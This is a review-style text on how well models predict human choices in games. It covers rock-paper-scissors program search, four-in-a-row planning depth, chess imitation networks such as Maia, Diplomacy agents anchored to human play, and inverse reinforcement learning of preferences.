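*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) gives partial support from a different task. People chose repeatedly among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points, and the researchers used AI to search for short programs that predicted these choices. In the program it found, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option, which amounts to a learning rate of 1 and looks like memory. The values of the other three options change gradually, moving towards an average of recent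 rewards. The program therefore predicts that a high reward on the last trial encourages people to stay with their choice, while high rewards on earlier trials encourage them to switch.

### Repeated rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a similar program search to compare people with language models. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices at rock-paper-scissors. They played 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents and knew that its strategy was fixed, but not what it was. Every opponent had a pattern that a player could exploit, such as usually playing the move that would have beaten the player's previous move. Four language models from 2025 played the same opponents under closely matched conditions.

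The search started from a program that picks each of the three moves with equal probability, which is the Nash equilibrium. A language model then proposed changes to the code, and the system kept versions that predicted held-out choices well or were simpler. On the human data, the best program predicted significantly better than an extended form of experience-weighted attraction that keeps separate values for each recent history of play. It predicted about as well as a recurrent network, and researchers can read its code.

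For each player, Wang and colleagues examined the simplest program that scored close to the best. The program for people learns the value of each move given what both players did in the previous round, and also counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead keep a table of how often each of the opponent's moves follows another, and the program for OpenAI's GPT 5.1 keeps a larger table.

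The difference matters against an opponent who cycles from rock to paper to scissors. Such an opponent plays each move a third of the time, so a player who tracks only how often each move appears has to discover the cycle through wins and losses. A player who tracks which move follows which can see it within a few rounds. Consistent with this, those three language models found the weaknesses of the simpler opponents sooner than people did and won more often overall, although people eventually reached similar win rates. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

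The program that best described people predicted the language models less well than the programs that best described those models, and those programs were also worse at predicting people. Wang and colleagues caution that the programs are hypotheses about how the players choose, and that the human one describes an average player. People who are very good at the game may well keep track of more.

### Planning in a game people have practised

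The choices so far have depended mostly on past results. In a board game, they also depend on what the player expects to happen next, so a model of human play must account for how far ahead people look. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions.

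Their model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a free square beside them, and multiplying each count by a weight. It then searches ahead, starting with the highest-scoring move. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first and finds a reply by White that cuts its score to 0.3. The second move now has the higher score, so the model explores it next. The model also drops moves with low scores, adds random noise, and sometimes leaves a pattern out, as an inattentive player would.

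Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each of 40 people, and it correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves held back from the fitting. Random guessing would be right 3% of the time on an empty board and 10% of the time with ten squares left. With parameters fitted to a person's games, the model also predicted which of two moves that person would prefer in positions chosen to be difficult, but it was right only 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its search had a correlation of 0.35 with the time people took over a move. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares it visited had a correlation of 0.54 with where they looked. Because the researchers had fitted the model only to moves, these correlations are evidence that people search ahead in a broadly similar way.

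To study the effects of practice, the researchers had 30 people play five sessions each. The players' estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total. They gained 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attributed an estimated 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The weights players gave to the patterns did not improve. Depth also rose with experience outside the laboratory, among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

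The model fits individuals best with a planning depth of four to six moves, which is more than people report. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the later moves in the plan are vague, because noise builds up along each line of play, and that the search often continues after the choice has settled. Changes in depth are therefore easier to interpret than its absolute level.

To find out how much better a model could predict people's moves, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on 10.9 million games from the mobile version. They made the networks larger until the predictions stopped improving. The largest predicted 41.7% of moves correctly, with an average log loss of 1.87 nats. The planning model, fitted to the same data with one set of parameters for everyone, had an average log loss 0.30 nats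 higher. This means the network typically gave the move that the person made a probability of about 15%, while the planning model gave it about 11%.

Kuperwajs and colleagues treat the network's score as an estimate of the noise ceiling. Because the network's only input is the board, the estimate applies only to forecasts that ignore who is playing. They looked for what the planning model lacked by examining positions where the network predicted the player's move and the planning model did not. One resulting change, to how the planning model weights defence, reduced its log loss by 0.03 nats, about a tenth of the gap between it and the network.

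Planning depth also varies with the problem. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people 90 puzzles in which they had to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing the same point twice. Some puzzles can be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, while others require planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the first attempts of 65 people with eight versions of a planner that differed only in depth. At each level of difficulty, the version that best matched people had the minimum depth the puzzles required. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because anyone who solves a hard puzzle at the first attempt will resemble a planner that can solve it. Still, a model with one fixed depth would not have captured the pattern.

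### First encounters with a game

People in negotiations and politics often face situations that they have never met before. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied the nearest equivalent in board games. They built 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, almost all of them new to the participants, and tested over 1,000 people. The boards differ in size and in how many pieces in a row a player needs. Some variants have unusual rules, for instance that diagonals do not count, that one player starts with two moves, or that the first to complete a line loses. (Games with this last rule are called misère games.)

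The Intuitive Gamer model scores each legal move using only the position immediately after it. A move gets points for extending the player's own line, for blocking the opponent's, and for being near the centre. The points for extending or blocking double with each piece in the line. In a game of four in a row, extending one's own line to three scores 2³ = 8. Blocking a square where the opponent could have made three scores less, 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7, because people tend to favour attack over defence. Stopping an immediate win scores 16, and winning scores 32. Being near the centre adds between 1 and 2. The model then picks a move at random, with much higher probabilities for moves with higher totals.

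The main competitor, the Expert Gamer, generalises the four-in-a-row model and searches about five moves deep. The researchers also used Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's search, and a player that moves at random.

In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game and judged how it would turn out, without playing it. Collins and colleagues combined each person's answers into an expected payoff for the first player. If someone gives a draw a 20% chance and expects the first player to win 75% of the other games, the expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4. To make the same judgement, each model plays against itself a few times and averages the results. The variation in the models' estimates best matched the variation in people's answers with about six simulated games per person.

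In another experiment, 302 people played 40 of the new games, plus tic-tac-toe, against each other. They played each game only once and made 9,892 moves in total.

| Model | Match to judged payoffs (R²) | Log-likelihood per move, compared with the Intuitive Gamer |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer (one step ahead) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Expert Gamer (about five moves deep) | 0.65 | −0.51 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.60 | not compared |
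| Random moves | 0.47 | −0.68 |

The 0.81 is practically at the noise ceiling, because the judgements of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half with an R² of 0.82. For the moves, a difference of 0.51 means that the one-step model typically gave the player's actual move 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did. The deeper model predicted moves only slightly better than assuming random play would. It often favoured strong moves that beginners do not see, and when it evaluated a position as lost, it rated many moves about equally.

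The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because the Expert Gamer also scores positions differently, taking in the whole board. Its amount of search comes from experienced four-in-a-row players, and Collins and colleagues did not refit it to beginners. However, a version of the Intuitive Gamer that searched more deeply matched the judged payoffs less well, which suggests that depth accounts for at least part of the result. Removing the randomness from the Intuitive Gamer's choices reduced R² to 0.53, a larger drop than switching to the Expert Gamer produced.

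Other people were no better than the Intuitive Gamer at predicting players' moves. A further 314 participants watched recordings of the games, which stopped at certain points, and distributed five clicks over the squares where they thought the player should move next. Their clicks gave the actual moves about the same probability as the model did. On most boards, the Intuitive Gamer also matched the distribution of clicks better than the Expert Gamer did. Random play was also closer to the clicks than the Expert Gamer was.

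The same simulations helped to predict decisions other than moves. The researchers predicted how much fun 246 other people expected each game to be from three features of the simulated games: how balanced they were, how much better the model did than a random player, and how long they lasted. The predictions had an R² of 0.57, with a ceiling of about 0.60. During play, participants could offer a draw, and they accepted 83 of 142 offers. Their answers fitted a trade-off between expected winnings and the time needed to finish, though they were somewhat more willing to play on for less if the game was fun.

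Towards the end of a game, versions with deeper search predicted players' moves about as well as the one-step model did. The one-step model was worse at predicting moves in misère games, where building lines, as it does, can lead to a loss, and in tic-tac-toe, which the participants already knew. Overall, it was the largest component in a mixture of the three models for 37 of the 41 games and 259 of the 302 players. The moves of the remaining players, about one in seven, fitted deeper search or random play better.

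The weak result on tic-tac-toe fits the finding that planning deepens with practice in four-in-a-row. To choose the right depth, a forecaster has to know how familiar the person is with the situation. Chess offers a much larger test of this because it has records of players at every level. All 121 games were contests between two players who could see the whole board, so Collins and colleagues leave open how far ahead people look when they can gain by cooperating or when more than two parties are involved.

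## Do programs trained to win predict the moves of human players?

Programs trained to win only partly predict the moves of human players. The strongest chess programs choose the same move as the human player in about 40% of positions, while programs trained to imitate people do so in up to 57%. Adding planning can make predictions more accurate than imitation alone, mainly for strong players, as long as the program starts from the moves people tend to play. In games that reward cooperation, a program that has only played against itself can predict people poorly and be a poor partner for them.

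### Engines and imitators in chess

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compared both kinds of program on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The players were rated between 1100 and 1900, and the site's average is about 1500. The test excluded each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left roughly 500,000 positions in each of nine rating bands.

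Two of the programs, Stockfish and Leela, were built to win. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, searched ahead and scored positions with rules written by experts. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned from self-play. The third program, Maia, has the same kind of neural network as Leela, but it was trained on human games to predict the move a person would make, and it does no search. There are nine versions of Maia, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band.

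| Program | Highest accuracy in any band | Rating of the players in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 5 moves deep | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

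Chess sites weaken Stockfish for beginners by limiting how far it searches, but this doesn't make it play more like a beginner. Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and for players of almost any level the best predictor was one of the strongest versions. Leela's accuracy hardly depended on the players' level. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players close to the level it had learned from. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 version predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and no version of Stockfish or Leela did better than that at any level.

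Engines predict human moves as well as they do partly because the best move is often the one a person plays. Sometimes there is only one good move, and it is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. All the programs were more accurate when the best move was much better than the second best. But Maia's lead over Leela was about the same when the best move was less obvious, and it persisted when people blundered.

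Adding a tree search of just ten simulated lines per move lowered Maia's accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Later work showed that the effect depends on the kind of search, so this drop may not mean that people don't plan in chess, or that simulating a plan is no help in predicting their moves.

Engines have since become much stronger without becoming better models of people. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) tested a recent Leela network without search on four sets of online games, and it matched 41% to 43% of human moves. That network belongs to a family of designs called Chessformer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the design added over 100 rating points to Leela's strength and that, when trained on human games instead, it became the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. The training target therefore matters more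 here than the power of the network.

### The record since 2020

Monroe and colleagues compared several generations of these programs on the same 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game.

| Program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-1, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
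| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version (5 million parameters) | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, middle version (23 million) | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, largest version (79 million) | 57.1% |

Maia-2 added little accuracy on this test, but its predictions were more consistent across skill levels. Because the nine original networks learned separately, they could predict that players would find a move at one level, miss it at the next and find it again at the one after. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The probability it gives to the correct move rises steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Changing only the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing only the opponent's altered it in at most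 6%. By this estimate, chess players adjust only slightly to their opponent's skill, which probably makes them easier to model than negotiators.

Much of the later improvement comes from giving models the game's history. A perfect player would hardly need it, because the current position, together with a few details such as castling rights, contains everything that matters for choosing the best move. But earlier moves can reveal what a human player is planning or has overlooked. Allie takes the whole game so far as input, and Maia-3 takes the current position and the seven before it. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the seven earlier positions raised accuracy substantially, and that adding more made no significant difference.

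### What the missing 43% may consist of

A model can be wrong 43% of the time even if it has learned everything it could. Suppose that in half of all positions, 90% of players make the same move, and in the other half, only 30% make the most popular move. A model that always predicts the most popular move will be right 60% of the time, and no model with the same information can do better.

Tang and colleagues point out that the ceiling on prediction accuracy in chess must be far below 100%, since even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position, but they don't estimate it. Measuring it directly would require giving players the same positions again, because outside the opening they rarely meet a position twice in their own games.

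The Maia-3 results give indirect evidence about the noise ceiling in chess. Increasing the model from 5 to 23 million parameters added 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, and increasing it from 23 to 79 million added only 0.5. Kuperwajs and colleagues used a similar plateau to estimate the noise ceiling in four-in-a-row. By the same reasoning, the ceiling in chess would be not far above 57%, but only for networks that have the same inputs as Maia-3 and do not calculate what would follow from each move.

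Every version of Maia is also less accurate on bad moves than on good ones, because good moves tend to be few and there are many ways to make a mistake. Siu and Istead found that accuracy rises with the ratings of both players, which they attribute to more randomness in weaker players' games. A forecaster who mainly wants to predict when people will make mistakes should therefore expect lower accuracy than the averages suggest.

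Accuracy also hides how well a model describes this variety. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the field for relying on a measure that ignores the natural variability of human decisions. On a test that measured probabilities, Maia-2 typically gave the actual move about 25%, compared with 21% for the best of the original versions. (These are geometric means, calculated from the perplexity scores that Tang and colleagues report.)

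### Models of individual players

Some of the apparent noise in a population's moves comes from stable differences between players. An early method adjusted a whole Maia network to one player's games, but it needed about 5,000 games to beat the general model. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many games, which would take around 1,000 hours.

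Their own method, Maia4All, needs 20 games from a new player. It first trains a version of Maia-2 on prototype players with long records, representing each by a list of numbers. A second network then finds the prototype most similar to the new player, and the program adjusts that prototype's numbers to fit the 20 games. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) describes a single model trained on far more players, which represents each of 47,864 people by a list of numbers. The paper reports an average accuracy of 59.0%, compared with 54.4% for the general model.

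The gain can be much smaller when the general model is better. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added 32 numbers per player to a system based on Maia-3. This reduced the average log loss by only 0.4% for players rated above 2500 and by 1.4% for those rated between 1000 and 1250. A new player's numbers began to help after about 60 moves, or two games. The studies' methods and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but knowing the player does not account for most of the missing 43% in any of them.

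Negotiators would want to predict what will happen when two particular people meet, which is harder. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this with eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna modelled each player using only their games against opponents outside this group, then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight.

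One type of model replaced the rating input with numbers learned for each player, which mainly brought the shares of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones. Another type adjusted the scores of five candidate moves to suit each player's style, which did much more to bring the choice of openings closer to the real one. Of the 40,320 ways to match eight models with eight players, the correct one gave the best fit for openings in the second type's games. These models had therefore learned something about each person that carried over to opponents missing from the training data. However, they only partly reproduced the real pattern, which is itself uncertain because some pairs of players had as few as 25 real games.

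### Tying a planner to human play

An imitation model estimates what people tend to do, and a planner estimates what would pay. Jacob and colleagues combined the two in a method called piKL. It starts from an imitation policy τ, the anchor, and looks for a policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from it. Formally, it chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

Here Q(a) is the expected reward from move a. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on moves that people rarely make. The parameter λ is the amount subtracted for each unit of divergence.

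At the best π, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total. A little more probability on move a changes the total at the rate

Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ

so this rate must be the same for every move. It follows that ln(π(a)/τ(a)) equals Q(a)/λ plus a constant, or

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

If people choose the first of two moves in a position 80% of the time, although the second is better by 0.1, the ratio of the second move's probability to the first's is 0.25 × exp(0.1/λ).

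| λ | Probability of the first move | Probability of the second move |
|---|---|---|
| No planning (very large λ) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

At λ = 0.1, always playing the second move would yield 0.1 more reward than the first but incur a divergence penalty of 0.1 × ln 5, or about 0.16, so the program plays each move some of the time. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is a tenth as large, and the program almost always plays the second move.

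If the anchor gives every move the same probability, the rule reduces to the noisy choice formula from the matrix games, with η = 1/λ. A human anchor adds information about which moves people tend to play. Two moves of equal value can then have very different probabilities, and a move with zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability however good it is.

When players move at the same time, the value of a move depends on what the others do. The program therefore samples moves for everyone, works out how well each alternative would have done, updates the policies and repeats. During this process it uses

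π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)]

with Q(a) as the average result so far. The extra term κ makes the early policies less decisive. As it shrinks to zero, the formula turns into the simpler one above.

Hanna's simulations of grandmasters used a rule of the same form to stop the models from playing too weakly. The program multiplied the probability of each candidate move by e^(−2c), where c is how much worse Stockfish rates the move than the best candidate, measured in pawns. A move rated half a pawn worse keeps 37% of its original probability before the probabilities are rescaled.

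### When search helps to predict a chess player

In chess, Jacob and colleagues got a similar effect from ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. A setting, c, controls how strongly the search favours moves the network rates as probable. When the network is Maia, a high c keeps the search close to human play, and a low c lets it follow small differences in estimated value. Each search simulated 50 lines of play. The Go network had learned from professional games.

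| Players | Imitation only | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The results in the table largely resolve the conflict with the earlier result for Maia. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had used search settings typical of a standard engine, which is designed to find strong moves. Jacob and colleagues found that search also reduced accuracy when it moved too far from the anchor, but improved accuracy when it stayed close. With a suitable c, search improved the probabilities the model gave to human moves as well as its first choice.

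The best setting added 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for players rated 1500 and 1.1 for players rated 1900. The best c also fell as ratings rose, so the search that best matched stronger players' moves responded to smaller differences in value. This agrees with evidence from four-in-a-row that people plan more deeply with practice, and with the finding that novices look about one move ahead. Even for players rated 1900, the gain from planning was small compared with the gain from imitation.

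Search improves the quality of play more than it improves average accuracy in predicting human moves. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a program that predicts how long a person would think about each position and searches more in positions where people take longer. Its time predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual thinking times. Search raised its overall accuracy in predicting moves by only 0.2 percentage points, and the benefit appeared at player ratings of 2300 and above.

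Zhang and colleagues then had Maia and several versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it. The two versions match human moves almost equally often, but a few bad moves can lose a game against a grandmaster. A model can therefore predict single decisions well and still produce unrealistic outcomes when it makes many in a row. Simulating a whole negotiation with a model of single offers could have the same problem.

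Search also makes predictions much more accurate for the strongest players. Carlson's system, Matilda, takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most probable and has Stockfish evaluate each one. A small network, trained on human games, then uses those evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, and log loss fell by 18.5%. Log loss fell by 11.6% for players rated from 2900 to 3000 and by 4.2% for those from 2800 to 2900. Below 2800 it fell by under 1%, but most of the blitz positions there had no Stockfish evaluations, so those figures are weak evidence of how useful search is at lower levels.

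Carlson trained matched versions with and without the evaluations to separate the effect of search from that of extra training data. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top predicted move failed for a tactical reason and the player had avoided it, as expected if these players calculate before they move.

Carlson's results for Go count against another possible explanation, that elite players memorise the moves engines recommend. Search evaluations improved forecasts for professionals about as much in games from 2014–15, mostly before strong Go programs existed, as in games from 2025. The evaluations made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

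Cleaning the data also mattered. Before Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules, they made up between 76% and 98% of the data for accounts rated above 3000. A model trained on the raw records would have been largely predicting other engines, but its results would have looked like evidence that engines predict people well.

By adding calculation, Matilda removed some of the prediction errors that remained for elite players when Maia-3's accuracy plateaued, so at least for those players the errors were not all noise. A limit on predictability estimated from one type of network can therefore be too low.

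### Diplomacy without talking

Diplomacy is closer to politics than chess is. Seven players, each in charge of a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres on a map. On every turn they secretly write orders for all their units and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and players rarely get far without such help, although they may turn on each other later. In the no-press version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. The program Cicero plays the full game, in which players can talk.

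A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play, predicted 29.1% of the orders in human games. A related program that started from human data predicted 37.8%. Both did poorly compared with imitation. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted orders about as accurately as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation policy when playing against copies of that policy. Planning thus made the program stronger without reducing its accuracy, but it didn't clearly improve the predictions, whereas in chess and Go it had.

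*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea during training. Its program, Diplodocus, treats the players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, so that some stick closely to the human anchor and others give more weight to reward. Diplodocus uses the whole mixture to predict what everyone will do but a very low λ to pick its own move, so it plays close to a best response to the human-like play it predicts from the others.

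The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. Seven equally skilled players would each average a score of 14.3%.

| Participant | Rank among the 43 with at least five games | Average score, with standard error |
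|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot, trained to beat an imitation of people | 6 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA, trained by self-play alone | 32 | 13% ± 3 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The 4-point gap to BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly 6 points. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three times its standard error, so the evidence that the human anchor helped against people is much stronger. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules allowed.

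The researchers also tested the programs' forecasts on about 630 held-out human games, because a high tournament score doesn't show that a program predicts people well. The unanchored programs, which had no continuing penalty for moving away from human play, became less accurate as training went on. This happened to DORA, which had never seen human data, and also to a program that began by imitating people and then trained by self-play. Diplodocus-High, which had the penalty, became much stronger while its accuracy stayed high. Starting from human data was not enough, because without the penalty, training for reward gradually erased what the program had learned about people.

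### Why self-play misses conventions

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy protects a program against any opponent, so the program doesn't need to account for human habits. The program loses that protection when players can gain by coordinating.

In a simple game, two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. A program that trains against copies of itself will settle on one side, depending on chance events early in training, and then score 1 every time. If it settled on the left and meets people who keep right, it scores 0. Its training scores don't reveal the problem, and more training only makes it choose left more consistently. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that even unlimited computing power doesn't help, because many conventions work equally well and people use only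 a few of them. Their clearest example is a program that learns to communicate by talking to copies of itself, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

This explains how DORA could be superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy and do well among copies of itself in the full game, yet finish 32nd among people. With seven players, much depends on recognising offers of help and knowing what others will see as a threat, and DORA had learned conventions for this that only it used.

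In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in a purely cooperative setting. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen to prepare and deliver soup. Programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a model that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than programs trained to work with that model. The pattern was the same but weaker with real human partners. The researchers also tried a planner that used a human model to anticipate its partner. It had an advantage only when that exact model controlled the partner, so a planner may gain little from a human model that is slightly wrong.

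## Can a model work out what people want from what they choose?

A model can infer people's goals from their choices only if it also assumes something about their mistakes. Without such an assumption, the same choices fit many different goals, including opposite ones. This ambiguity has little effect on forecasts in familiar situations, but it matters a lot when incentives change.

In board games the rules set the goal, so a forecaster only has to model how well people pursue it. In negotiation and politics, the forecaster also has to work out what people want. A union leader who rejects a pay offer may want more money, may want to look tough before a leadership vote, or may have misread the offer.

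### Running a planner backwards

A planner starts from a reward and computes what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it. To do so, it needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action rise with its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

This is the noisy choice formula from the matrix games, with β in place of η. Researchers knew the payoffs in those games and estimated the noise, but here the payoffs are unknown too.

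Suppose a customer can choose a fast delivery or a cheap one. A customer who cares mostly about speed values the fast offer 1 unit more than the cheap one, and a customer who cares mostly about price values it 1 unit less. With β = 1, the first picks the fast offer 73% of the time and the second 27%. If a supplier initially thinks both types are equally likely, one fast choice raises the probability that the customer cares mostly about speed to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. With β = 2, which assumes more consistent choices, the probability rises to 88% and then 98%. A forecaster who overestimates how consistent people are will therefore become too sure of what they want too soon. A similar calculation can estimate a negotiator's reservation value from the offers they turn down.

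The method needs a list of possible goals, which is hard to write for a real negotiation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a program in which a language model proposes the goals and estimates how likely each action would be given each goal. In the paper's tests, an agent walks towards restaurants, some of which are closed, and the program infers how the agent ranks them.

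Even with the right candidates, how often someone picks one option over another shows only the product of β and the difference in value. A person with β = 2 and a difference of 0.5 picks the better option 73% of the time, and so does a person with β = 1 and a difference of 1. The first person cares less about which option they get but chooses more consistently for a given difference in value. More choices between the same two options can't separate β from the difference. Choices between other options can show how large one difference is relative to another. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, the second difference is twice the first, as long as β is the same for both.

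### When the same mistake keeps coming back

Boltzmann rationality assumes that a person's mistakes are independent of one another, but people often repeat the same mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model given the goal of getting to work quickly still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it assumes that the first four days carry no information about the fifth.

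If the goal is unknown, the error appears in the inferred reward instead. With β = 2 and an advantage of 1 for route B, the chance of taking A is 12% on any one day and about 1 in 5,000 on all four days. Almost any other explanation fits better, so the model will infer that the commuter likes route A, when the commuter may just be taking it out of habit.

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the formula to whole policies instead of single actions:

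P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the average return from following policy π. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but the model now assumes that a person keeps the same policy, including its mistakes. Each observed action changes the probabilities of the policies, so after a person takes route A for a few days, the model predicts route A.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their new model on recordings of pairs of people playing the cooking game Overcooked. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as behavioural cloning, although it had no human training data and adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes. But it was given the reward, which in Overcooked comes from delivering soup. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain behaviour when it is given the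 goal, it can't be trusted to infer the goal from behaviour.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

A better model of mistakes still has to come from somewhere, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't come from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which contains everything the person wants, and a decision procedure p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and error. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Take a seller who rejects every offer for a house below £100,000 and accepts any other. At least four pairs explain this:

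| What the seller wants | How the seller decides |
|---|---|
| To sell for £100,000 or more, and not for less | Always picks the best option |
| The exact reverse | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Follows this rule whatever the goal |
| To sell for £80,000 or more | Overestimates what the next buyer will offer |

The second row is the negative of the first. An agent that perfectly minimises the opposite reward behaves exactly like a rational agent maximising the original one. More generally, any reward is compatible with the observed behaviour, because some decision procedure ignores that reward and still produces the behaviour. More data doesn't help, because this is true even if we know what the person would do in every situation.

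When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner p and a reward R, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running p on R gives the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Describing a seller as wanting nothing and following a rule takes a program barely longer than that, so this absurd explanation is among the simplest. The program for the reversed seller is only two minus signs longer than the one for the rational seller.

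A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how much of the behaviour is error. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of every such effect.

The claim about realistic explanations is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier answers. The claims about the absurd explanations are proved, but only for programming languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation.

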